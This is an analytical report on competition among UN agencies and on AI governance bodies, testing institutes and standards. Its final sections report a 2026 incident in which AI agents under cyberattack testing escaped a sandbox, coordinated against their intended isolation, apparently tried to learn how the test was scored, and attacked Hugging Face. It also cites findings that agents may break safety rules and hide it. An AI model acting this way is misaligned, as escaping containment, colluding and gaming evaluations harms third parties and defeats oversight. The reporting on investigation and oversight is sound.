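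OCHA can manage pooled funds fairly impartially because it runs few relief projects itself. Merging it with UNHCR and IOM, which together received about 18 per cent of CERF's grants in 2010–11, would put the manager of the funds and two of their recipients under one head. Unless someone else took over the funds, the new body would have the same conflict of interest as a cluster lead, on a much larger scale.

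The most advanced proposal in April 2026 was to merge UN Women and UNFPA. UN News' *UN80 Initiative enters ‘delivery phase’, as Member States review progress* (2026) reports a first assessment that a merger would give the two agencies a stronger joint presence in more than 150 countries. UNFPA's head, Diene Keita, called a merger on this scale "very complex" and wanted it to happen in phases, with safeguards to keep services running. Agency heads have an interest in giving such warnings, but an interruption in maternity care would do real harm. Officials left the decision to member states. Governments created UN Women itself by merging four smaller UN bodies in 2010, but those had little money or field staff to defend. The UNAIDS board has already rejected the Secretary-General's proposal to close the programme.

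UN80 also includes the UN Data Commons, which would put statistics from many agencies on one public platform without requiring any agency to merge or close. Officials expected it to open by September 2026. It resembles the shared register more closely than any of the mergers do.

### Why the vaccine committee had less to fight over

The vaccine committee had advantages that the other arrangements had only in part. Its task was narrow, and everyone involved could count doses. The members of a country fund had to compare clinics with wells and schools, which have no common unit, and splitting the money equally was an easy way to avoid the comparison. Gavi's money was for the vaccine alone, so no member could divert it to other work. In Delivering as One, the power and most of the money stayed with each agency's headquarters.

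The members also had no better alternative, because emergency cholera vaccine was so scarce that a government or charity refused by the committee could hardly find a large supply elsewhere. By contrast, an agency that loses in a country fund can still approach donors directly, because the fund holds only a small part of the relief money. This difference may matter more than the quality of the committee. If donors want pooled funds to reduce competition, they will have to put much more of their money into them and stop making large grants outside them.

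A neutral allocator helped in CERF, where the deciding official has no projects to protect, but that official still depended on what the agencies reported. Deadlines are harder to judge. They forced quick decisions on vaccines, where applications come with evidence that outsiders can check, but in the country funds, speed often meant inviting a single organisation and not recording why. A deadline therefore seems safest where the allocator can verify a request quickly.

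When the vaccine committee began work, its four members kept their own boards, budgets and names. A merger requires organizations to give up all three, and the governments that have to approve it sit on the boards that would disappear.

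## The United Nations' AI bodies: the Scientific Panel, ITU, UNESCO and the technology office

The UN offices that work on AI have been disputing which of them should advise governments about it, and who gets the posts and donations that tend to follow. The dispute is recent and involves little money compared with spending on refugee camps or HIV drugs. Diplomats, budget officials and a former negotiator have each described part of the dispute.

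### The envoy and the agencies

In 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, as technology envoy. In October 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body on AI with about 38 experts. The following March the body presented member states with plans for several new institutions. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported that the negotiations had opened a "turf war". According to diplomats at the UN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO objected that they already did what Gill proposed.

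The agencies were partly right that the advisory body's proposals overlapped with existing work. The body wanted a new forum outside the UN to harmonise AI standards, although technical standards are one of ITU's main jobs. It wanted a partnership to spread skills and technology to poorer countries, where ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were already working. It also wanted a group to meet every year to discuss how to govern AI, and ITU had held its AI for Good summit since 2017. But ITU's summit and UNESCO's ethical guidelines could not replace the proposed scientific panel, which would report every six months and warn governments of new dangers. Neither agency had anything like the proposed $10 billion global fund.

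The advisory body, whose members Secretary-General Guterres had chosen, also proposed a "small, agile" AI office in the UN secretariat, which he headed. The proposal would thus give him more staff. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, attributes poor coordination inside the UN to the specific mandates of UN entities, none of which covers AI as a whole. This explanation is plausible and differs from Oweke's, because narrow mandates could produce overlaps and gaps even if every office had secure funding. But it also leads naturally to the conclusion that the UN needs a new office with a broad mandate.

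The American government sided with the existing agencies. In a confidential paper that Lynch saw, it told other governments that new UN bodies were "premature" until someone had identified gaps in the old ones. It worried that a new forum might duplicate the World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and charities already discussed digital policy. It suggested that existing agencies study AI in their own fields, such as weather forecasting or food.

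This is weak evidence that ITU and UNESCO lobbied. Successful lobbying might look like this, but Washington had its own reasons. It did not want the UN at the centre of international work on AI, while a Chinese diplomat said at the talks that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance".

### Ten posts and a missing map

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked for a UN office on digital technology anyway. The Secretary-General proposed turning the envoy's staff into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and adding ten posts: a director, eight officers and an assistant. Several of the officers would work on policy research or coordination, where other agencies feared competition.

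The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which blocked those posts until someone had mapped the existing coordinating bodies, explained its reasoning in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). In the passages that CADE reproduces, the committee wanted to avoid "duplication and overlap" and questioned the growth of the office's policy and research section. It also wanted the office to develop in phases and the Assembly to reconsider the office's needs in the next budget.

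This is the best support for the agencies' complaint among official documents, because the committee had no AI programme of its own to protect. But the committee found only that the overlaps were unclear, not that the office duplicated anyone's work. The United Nations refers readers to a map of existing efforts in *Governing AI for Humanity*, but the advisory body drew that map and finished it before the committee asked for a fuller one.

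The refusal was reasonable, but it may have worsened the competition the committee wanted to limit. Without the ten posts, ODET had to rely more on donors and needed something visible to offer them, such as a panel of famous scientists.

### Resolution 79/325

Negotiating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue took another eight months, mostly in closed meetings of governments. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* counts only two sessions, each a couple of hours long, that were open to civil society, academics and industry. In June 2025, China and the G77, the bloc of 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, were still refusing to support the draft. Global Partners Digital (2025), a rights group that followed the talks, reported that the G77 and China wanted to put help for developing countries first and keep governments in charge.

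According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel was run and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Iran insisted that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

The UN General Assembly adopted the compromise, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General would recommend 40 experts for the Scientific Panel after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them to serve in a personal capacity for three years. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed at most two members of the same nationality or from the same institution.

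Governments left out much of what they could not agree on. Oweke, who helped negotiate the text, calls it vague and blames "political expediency". At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves. This protects the Panel from having governments approve its work line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summary for policymakers. But experts who meet mostly online and are unfamiliar with UN procedure need more help from UN staff, so the choice of staff matters more.

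The UN had to find that staff within its existing resources. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, back to back with ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for 2027 in New York, where the Secretariat is based, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. This saved governments some travel.

### Nine days in Geneva and New York

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. It warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The same day, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that ITU was convening its own commission, the AI for Good Global Commission.

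Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) announced the commission on 2 July. The software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Of the 44 founding members on the published list, 27 come from companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and eight are presidents or ministers. The head of ITU is vice-chair, and the heads of UNESCO and UNDP are members. The commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended.

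ITU describes a division of labour, although the sequence looks like a rival launch. In its *Strategic Overview*, the AI for Good Global Commission promises to complement the Panel and the Dialogue. ITU announced that Panel members would speak at its summit and that the summit's policy sessions would build on the Dialogue. The format also had a precedent, since ITU and UNESCO have run a similar commission on broadband internet for more than 15 years. The July launch could reflect ITU's yearly calendar as easily as a wish to upstage the Panel.

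The commission's topics overlap with the Panel's. The commission plans to consider the limits of language models, the concentration of computing power, and how reliance on AI affects young people's judgment. The Panel's seven areas include the economy, personal autonomy and child safety. Their methods differ greatly. The Panel reviews published research, while the commission brings together people who build AI, buy it or make policy on it.

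Common Dreams, a left-leaning American news site, compared the two launches and expected the public to distrust a commission "full of Big Tech executives". The commission's members could in principle contribute information the Panel lacks, because several of them run companies whose models outsiders cannot fully inspect. However, the published plans do not commit any company to disclose more. A company could also cite its seat on a friendly commission when a stricter body asks for information, as with the lenient prison visitors in Bosnia. No company is known to have done so, and the Panel has no right to demand information anyway.

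The overview lists ITU as the commission's secretariat but lists no funder. Any company money for the commission in 2026 should appear in ITU's yearly report on voluntary contributions.

### Testing Oweke's charge

Oweke had claimed three weeks earlier that UN bodies short of donations fight over mandates, lobby governments and interpret the rules in their own favour. Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* confirms that he was the G77's lead negotiator, so he was in a position to see this behaviour.

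He also took part in the talks. In 2025 he praised the agreement as "science guiding dialogue, and dialogue amplifying evidence into cooperation", but his later description was much less warm. His is one insider's account, and when he writes that "governments" wanted something, he may largely be describing what his own bloc wanted.

The claim about mandates has the best support. Lynch's diplomatic sources described the same fight two years earlier, and the budget committee was worried enough about overlap to withhold posts. The diplomats were anonymous and came from the same small circle as Oweke, so their account isn't fully independent of his.

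The claim about lobbying is harder to check. Most of the talks on the resolution were closed, so there is no public transcript to show whether governments repeated the agencies' arguments. The American paper of 2024 made the same case as ITU and UNESCO, but the United States could have arrived at its reasons independently.

Gill describes the UN's work more favourably. In GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated*, he says separate bodies with narrow mandates used to discuss AI, and the UN is now bringing these conversations onto one "horizontal platform" for all 193 member states. This describes the Dialogue fairly, but Gill's office would be at the centre of such a platform, and that was much of what the agencies objected to in 2024.

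None of these other accounts attributes the rivalry to money. The timing also counts against Oweke's explanation, because the rivalry was under way by April 2024 and the deepest cuts in American funding came in 2025. Shrinking donations may have intensified the rivalry, but they cannot have started it. ITU and UNESCO also defended their mandates even though they receive dues from their members. An agency whose dues are safe still has a reason to protect its mandate, since members are unlikely to keep paying for a task that another office has taken over. Competition for mandates is therefore part of funding competition in a broader sense, and funding agencies entirely from dues would not end it.

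### The secretariat

The choice of the Panel's secretariat comes closest to a testable case of Oweke's third claim, about self-serving readings of procedure. He writes that governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want ODET to do the job, and looked instead to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN entities working in the field.

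Gill and ODET ended up coordinating the secretariat. Its staff include people from ITU and UNESCO, and it can draw on other parts of the UN. The UN says the secretariat may also give the Panel "substantive" help if asked, which goes further than the role Oweke describes. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

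| | What governments wanted, according to Oweke | What the UN set up |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Not ODET | Gill and ODET |
| Where staff come from | Entities in the Inter-Agency Working Group | ODET, ITU and UNESCO, with help from others |
| What they do | Administration and logistics | Administration, logistics and substantive help on request |
| Who controls the findings | The Panel | The Panel |

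The resolution's wording does not show that anyone twisted the rules. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" by drawing on capacities across the UN, "including those of" the working group. The text does not mention ODET, which fits Oweke's account of governments' reluctance, but it does not exclude it either. ODET belongs to the Secretariat, while ITU and UNESCO are separate agencies with their own governing bodies, so a Secretary-General could sensibly read the request as permission to put ODET in charge. This reading favoured an office that reports to the Secretary-General, and that office may well have argued for it. Governments that distrusted ODET could have ruled it out by name if they had been able to agree to.

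Basing the secretariat in the working group instead would have given an advantage to ITU and UNESCO, the envoy's two main rivals, which jointly lead the group. The result looks more like a compromise than a victory, since staff from all three now work in one team led by the envoy. Unlike the agencies in the UN's country pilots, the three have a single product to deliver by a fixed date, and the experts who write it do not work for any of them.

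Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden still want a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work, because ODET has its own policy mandate. That mandate includes advocating for digital cooperation and advising the UN's leaders on technology, so ODET benefits if the Panel's findings support the policies it promotes. A relief agency that led a cluster while competing for the cluster's money had a similar conflict. ODET's conflict is milder because it does not compete with the Panel for a place on the Panel's agenda, but it may compete for the same donors.

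### Whose money and whose interests

Tucker and colleagues find the Panel's list of donors awkward. The Panel warns that a few rich countries and firms control AI, but it depends on funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was built on technology wealth. The list includes no developing countries, although they did the most to create the Panel, and it includes neither the United States nor China.

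This list resembles the early stages of WHO's drift towards donors' priorities, but there is no evidence yet that donors have shaped the Panel's topics. Its first report covers farming, education and culture as well as the dangers of advanced AI. Tucker and colleagues complain that frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, but they attribute this to the research interests of prominent members rather than to donors. They ask the Panel to explain how it ranks topics.

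They also criticize the Panel's methods. The Panel is supposed to report disagreement as well as consensus, but it presents broad agreement and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so readers can't tell which points divided the experts or how many dissented. Its calendar is also political, because its annual report has to be ready for the Dialogue.

One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that first recommended the Panel. Tech Policy Press published the article even though it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the body being criticized. Similarly, the Gates Foundation paid for research that embarrassed Gavi.

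The experts' own interests may matter more than the grants. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. One is Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). State ties are also an issue. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, when the General Assembly appointed the experts, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over one whom Russia had nominated.

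Resolution 79/325 requires donors' contributions to be public. Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish those declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with practice at three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review confidential forms. They recommend the European Medicines Agency's approach, together with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside.

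*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 25 September in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, these donors had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The word "conflicts" could mean that a member declared a tie and stepped aside from the relevant work, as conflict-of-interest rules are meant to work, or that nobody managed the tie at all. Published declarations would let readers tell which happened without relying on either the newspaper or the UN.

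Four days earlier, the Panel had published its first thematic brief, a short report that it can issue between annual reports, about an incident involving one of those companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It expresses greater concern about how developers now train these agents, which can leave them with aims that nobody gave them and a willingness to break safety rules and hide what they have done.

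A panel protecting AI companies would probably not have written this brief. Its finding about training also affects OpenAI's competitors, including those that employ Panel members. One brief is a small sample, though, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel released this one as an unedited advance version, in time for the yearly meeting of world leaders in New York.

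The brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, partly because a local failure could spread across borders. Collective security is the UN's founding purpose, so the advice could be read as favouring the UN's own mandate. But anyone can check the argument, and one company's agents breaching another company's systems is a fair example of a failure that crosses organisational boundaries.

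### Other causes of the overlap

Rivalry between states better explains the creation of the new bodies than the quarrel between the offices. Only the United States pushed back at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, a harder position than that of the Biden administration, which preferred to use existing agencies. China supported a global framework and warned against leaving AI to a group of wealthy nations.

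Developing countries had their own reasons for wanting a new forum. Oweke explains that many of them feel others designed the global rules on corporate tax and debt, and that unfair rules are painful to correct later. They see the UN as the only place where every country can help shape the rules on AI from the beginning, so they don't consider an OECD principle or a summit of invited governments a substitute, even if it covers a similar subject.

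This argument justifies much of the overlap between the UN and smaller groups of countries. It does less to justify the overlap inside the UN, because nearly every government also belongs to ITU and UNESCO. If developing countries had wanted only a universal forum, they could have expanded the mandate of either agency. They may have preferred the General Assembly because it covers every subject that AI affects.

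American opposition also affects funding. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists a lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and weak enforceability as separate challenges for the Panel and the Dialogue. The first two are connected, because a government that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to pay for it, which leaves the UN's offices with fewer donors to approach. Company secrecy limits what the Panel can find out, but it has little to do with who runs a secretariat or hosts a conference.

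Governments' upcoming review of the Global Digital Compact will give the UN's AI offices another reason to compete. The review could lead to treaty talks or to the end of the UN's AI work, so every office involved has an incentive to show beforehand that it is indispensable. If the rivalry grows as the review approaches, even among offices with stable funding, that would suggest they are competing for mandates rather than donations.

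### Which overlaps are duplication

The table sorts the work of the UN's AI bodies by task.

| Task | Who does it | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing research on AI | The Panel | No real duplication inside the UN |
| Ethical principles and technical standards | UNESCO and ITU | Division of labour |
| Coordinating the UN's AI work | ODET and the Inter-Agency Working Group | Duplication of mandates |
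| Yearly conferences | The Dialogue, ITU's summit and the WSIS Forum | Partial duplication |
| Discussion between leaders and companies | ITU's commission and the Dialogue | Partial duplication |
| Helping poorer countries to use AI | ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and others | Unclear |

The Panel's closest counterpart, the International AI Safety Report, is outside the UN. The UN agencies' claim to be doing the work already does not hold for scientific assessment, because UNESCO's guidelines set out how people ought to use AI and ITU's standards deal with technical matters.

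The clearest duplication is in coordination. ODET's mandate includes strengthening coordination across the UN on digital technology, and the working group already coordinated the same entities on AI. A second coordinator does not check the first one's results, and it adds meetings for the offices both try to coordinate. ODET covers all digital technology and has a permanent staff, while the working group depends on people lent by its members. These differences may be a reason to have ODET staff the group, but they do not justify two separate coordinators. The leaked UN paper's suggestion to put AI units under one senior official would go further, and would meet the same objections from agencies that the envoy met in 2024.

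In July 2026 the Dialogue, ITU's summit and the WSIS Forum took place in Geneva in the same week and covered many of the same subjects. The Dialogue feeds into negotiations between governments, whereas ITU's summit is largely a showcase for technology, so merging them would lose something. Holding the events together saved travel, but small delegations still had to choose between simultaneous sessions. ITU's commission adds another meeting, one day after the Dialogue, where presidents and executives discuss trust in AI and access to it. The Dialogue was open to governments and companies alike. The commission's selective membership may allow franker talk, but it leaves out most of the governments that wanted a universal forum. Unless the commission produces something the Dialogue cannot, such as information that companies have not published or money for projects, the two will be hard to distinguish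 except by who is invited.

The help that UN entities give to poorer countries is probably the most likely place for costly duplication, because donors can pay for it project by project and each agency can show results under its own name. The HIV donors came to run parallel systems in Zambia and Uganda in this way. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", although the Panel's job is to assess research. The resolution also encourages every UN entity to do more capacity-building within its own mandate. Two agencies can usefully divide the work by training officials in different countries, but they waste a ministry's time if they both train its staff in the same subject. Finding such overlap requires a list of projects in each country, much like the map of coordinating bodies that the budget committee wanted from the UN.

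## Testing frontier models: the network of national institutes and competing technical standards

The UN Panel's experts review studies of frontier models but do not run the models themselves. Several governments have institutes that do, and ten members cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each institute gets its money from its own government, so the Network is an example of how oversight develops when the bodies involved hardly compete for the same donors.

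### Ten members and ten budgets

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not members.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name, and Britain became coordinator for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a sharper focus on measurement and calls public trust vital to the adoption of AI. Britain and the United States, which both pay for the Network's work, had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year, so the Network followed their priorities.

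The members have no common budget to compete for, so if one leaves, the others lose its expertise but can still pay their staff. The Network also has no legal powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model or admit inspectors. Its members can test only what their own laws give them access to or what developers voluntarily share. The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any member, but it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on frontier models only since August 2026.

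### Advice for testers

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points agreed at the San Diego meeting. They include deciding what a test is for before running it, describing methods well enough for others to repeat them, reporting uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. These are ordinary good scientific practice, and the members gave up little by agreeing to them.

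In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can mark. One section covers "capability elicitation", or adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can really do.

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 cybersecurity questions. The first uses the default settings, and the model refuses 30 questions and gets 40 right. The second rewrites its prompts until the refusals stop, and the model gets 65 right. Both scores are accurate, but the first measures how the model performs for ordinary users and the second measures what it is able to do. The Network advises evaluators to choose between these aims in advance, mark every model by the same criteria and record each change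 to the prompts. Without such records, the gap between 40 and 65 looks like one institute's mistake rather than a difference in what they tested.

The document also warns about old and leaked tests. A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near the top, and a model may do well because its developer trained it on the questions. Evaluators should check automatic marking against human judgment on a sample of answers, and remember that automation makes them more likely to test whatever a machine can easily mark.

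The document leaves out much of what matters most for frontier AI, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps someone do harm, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The members have, however, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems in a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, published in 2025 as *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

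The guidance is a common good, like the register of test results in the earlier example, but this time the agencies produced it. They also divided up questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, France's about priorities when resources are short, and Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose. None of them risked losing a grant by helping the others. But the Network has published mainly methods and lessons, which are much easier to produce than a running record of every member's results on particular models would be.

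Competition is probably not the main obstacle to such a record. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues for openness. But according to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would withhold data from tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Publishing this data could help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data.

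### American interests in the Network

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Its participation is meant to spread practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST added that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated testing.

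The July document supports that boast. It calls the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, the most notable work it builds on and repeatedly refers readers to it. Companies that already follow NIST's advice would have little to change if the Network's version became the international norm. Other members also have an interest in its adoption, since the document recommends looking for tests in Britain's Inspect software and in Moonshot, from a foundation in Singapore.

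The advice is mildly self-serving, though the reward is mainly influence over technical practice, which can help a country's companies, rather than a larger budget for the institute. This does not make the advice wrong, since NIST's draft may have been the most complete text available and both testing tools are useful.

### A second yardstick at ITU

The Network's guidance overlaps with the work of four other bodies.

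| Product | Date | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ITU's F.748.44 | Approved March 2025 | Abilities to measure in large AI models, and ways to measure them |
| ITU's F.748.77 | Approved December 2025 | General procedure and criteria for assessing such models |
| OECD reporting framework | February 2025 | Companies' answers to questions about how they manage risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition February 2026 | Review of research on the risks of advanced AI |
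| UN Panel's preliminary report | July 2026 | Review of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Network's guidance | July 2026 | How to choose, run and record automated tests |

The Network's work overlaps most closely with that of ITU, which registered its first standard on the subject in June 2024, five months before the Network existed. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) covers models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Its criteria are understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and it includes both automatic and human scoring. ITU expects the criteria to help developers improve their products and customers choose between them.

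The second standard sets out a general framework. ITU approved it on 14 December 2025, less than two weeks after the San Diego meeting, and published it in March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). ITU describes its work in this area as a "unified testing yardstick".

The two efforts seem to have had little formal contact. ITU's entry for the first standard lists no partner organisation, and its entry for the second lists groups from two other standards bodies but not the Network. In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, and ITU's summit in Geneva held its own seminar on AI benchmarks, which RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) describes.

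A Chinese-led test system builds on the ITU standard F.748.44, while the Network's guidance builds on an American draft. ITU lists the standard's four editors but not their employers, so its public entry does not show how far Chinese institutions shaped the text. All nine countries in the Network belong to ITU, as does China. The governments that formed the Network could have worked through ITU, but would have had to agree on methods with China.

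So far the duplication is only partial. F.748.44 mainly covers which abilities to measure, and the Network's guidance mainly covers how to run and record a test, so an evaluator could follow both. If some governments accepted only tests under one system and others only tests under its rival, a developer would have to test the same model twice, at greater cost. Comparing the two sets of results would still provide a useful check, but the two organisations have no formal link through which to do that.

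The OECD's reporting framework overlaps less with testing. Companies voluntarily answer questions about how they identify risks, test their models and keep them secure, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies' stated practices, but the framework gives the OECD no access to the models. If a company reported that it isolates dangerous tests from the internet, the OECD could not check whether the isolation works.

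### Two reviews that agree

Yoshua Bengio helps lead both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. The Safety Report's second edition came out five months before the Panel's preliminary report.

The Safety Report and the Panel reached similar findings on testing. The Safety Report concluded that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The Panel warned of lagging safeguards and too little independent assessment. The Safety Report also described developers that had added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, and the Panel noted that developers were holding back risky models. Both observations about developers depend on what the companies decided and disclosed.

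The two teams' agreement is weak confirmation, because they read much of the same research and neither could check inside a company. They agreed despite having different funders, which suggests that reliance on company documents matters more here than who funds the work.

The Panel's wider membership is politically useful, because governments that ignore a British-commissioned review may listen to the Panel. But the wider membership does little to test whether the first review got the science right.

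### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find the limits of their abilities and had confined them to a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien 2026) dates their escape from the sandbox to about 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test.

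Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had entered its internal systems and that the company had informed law enforcement but did not yet know whose models were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion with their own tests only on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI had therefore taken nine or ten days to realise that its models had escaped. It told the public on 21 July.

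No testing institute or international body appears in these accounts of the discovery. The Network's guidance, completed the same month, would not have covered the test, because OpenAI was testing agents.

American law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Federal law imposes no duty to report, and California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fell outside all four. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

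The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains in its account of another case. In July, however, the EU had no means of enforcing this duty. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about its incident before making it public. According to Foo (2026), Anthropic had done the same about tests in which its models hacked three companies. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both statements can be true, since a company can inform the Commission without informing Parliament.

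The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the Office questioned both companies about the summer's incidents because it considered their voluntary documents insufficient.

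Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these cases, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *AI must remain under human direction*. One likely difficulty is that the Act governs models companies put on the European market, and one of OpenAI's models had not been released.

Outside Europe, no international body had a duty to act or a right of access. The UN Panel published its brief on the incident in September but had no power to demand evidence. No body is set up to independently investigate a serious incident inside a frontier AI company on behalf of more than one government. The AI Office comes closest, but it acts for only 27 countries, under a law whose reach is uncertain.

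### Investigation by invitation

The most detailed outside investigation came from METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

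OpenAI set the terms, including the dates that the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI did not invite the least demanding investigator it could find, although the experience of the prison monitors in Bosnia suggests that a company would. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

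But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR needs companies to let it in again, much as the charity in Goma needed its donors to renew its contracts. Dependence on access can therefore make an investigator cautious even when no money is involved. The researchers' candour makes their findings easier to trust, but readers cannot tell what a team with a legal right of entry would have written.

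Before its report came out, METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. METR has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work. The case for the proposal still holds, because the public learned most of these details only after OpenAI chose to give outsiders access.

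The team needed resources as well as access. It had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The $400,000 worth of model use equals about a tenth of what the UN's technology office has received through its shared fund. An international body on the UN's present budgets could not do this often, even if companies gave it access.

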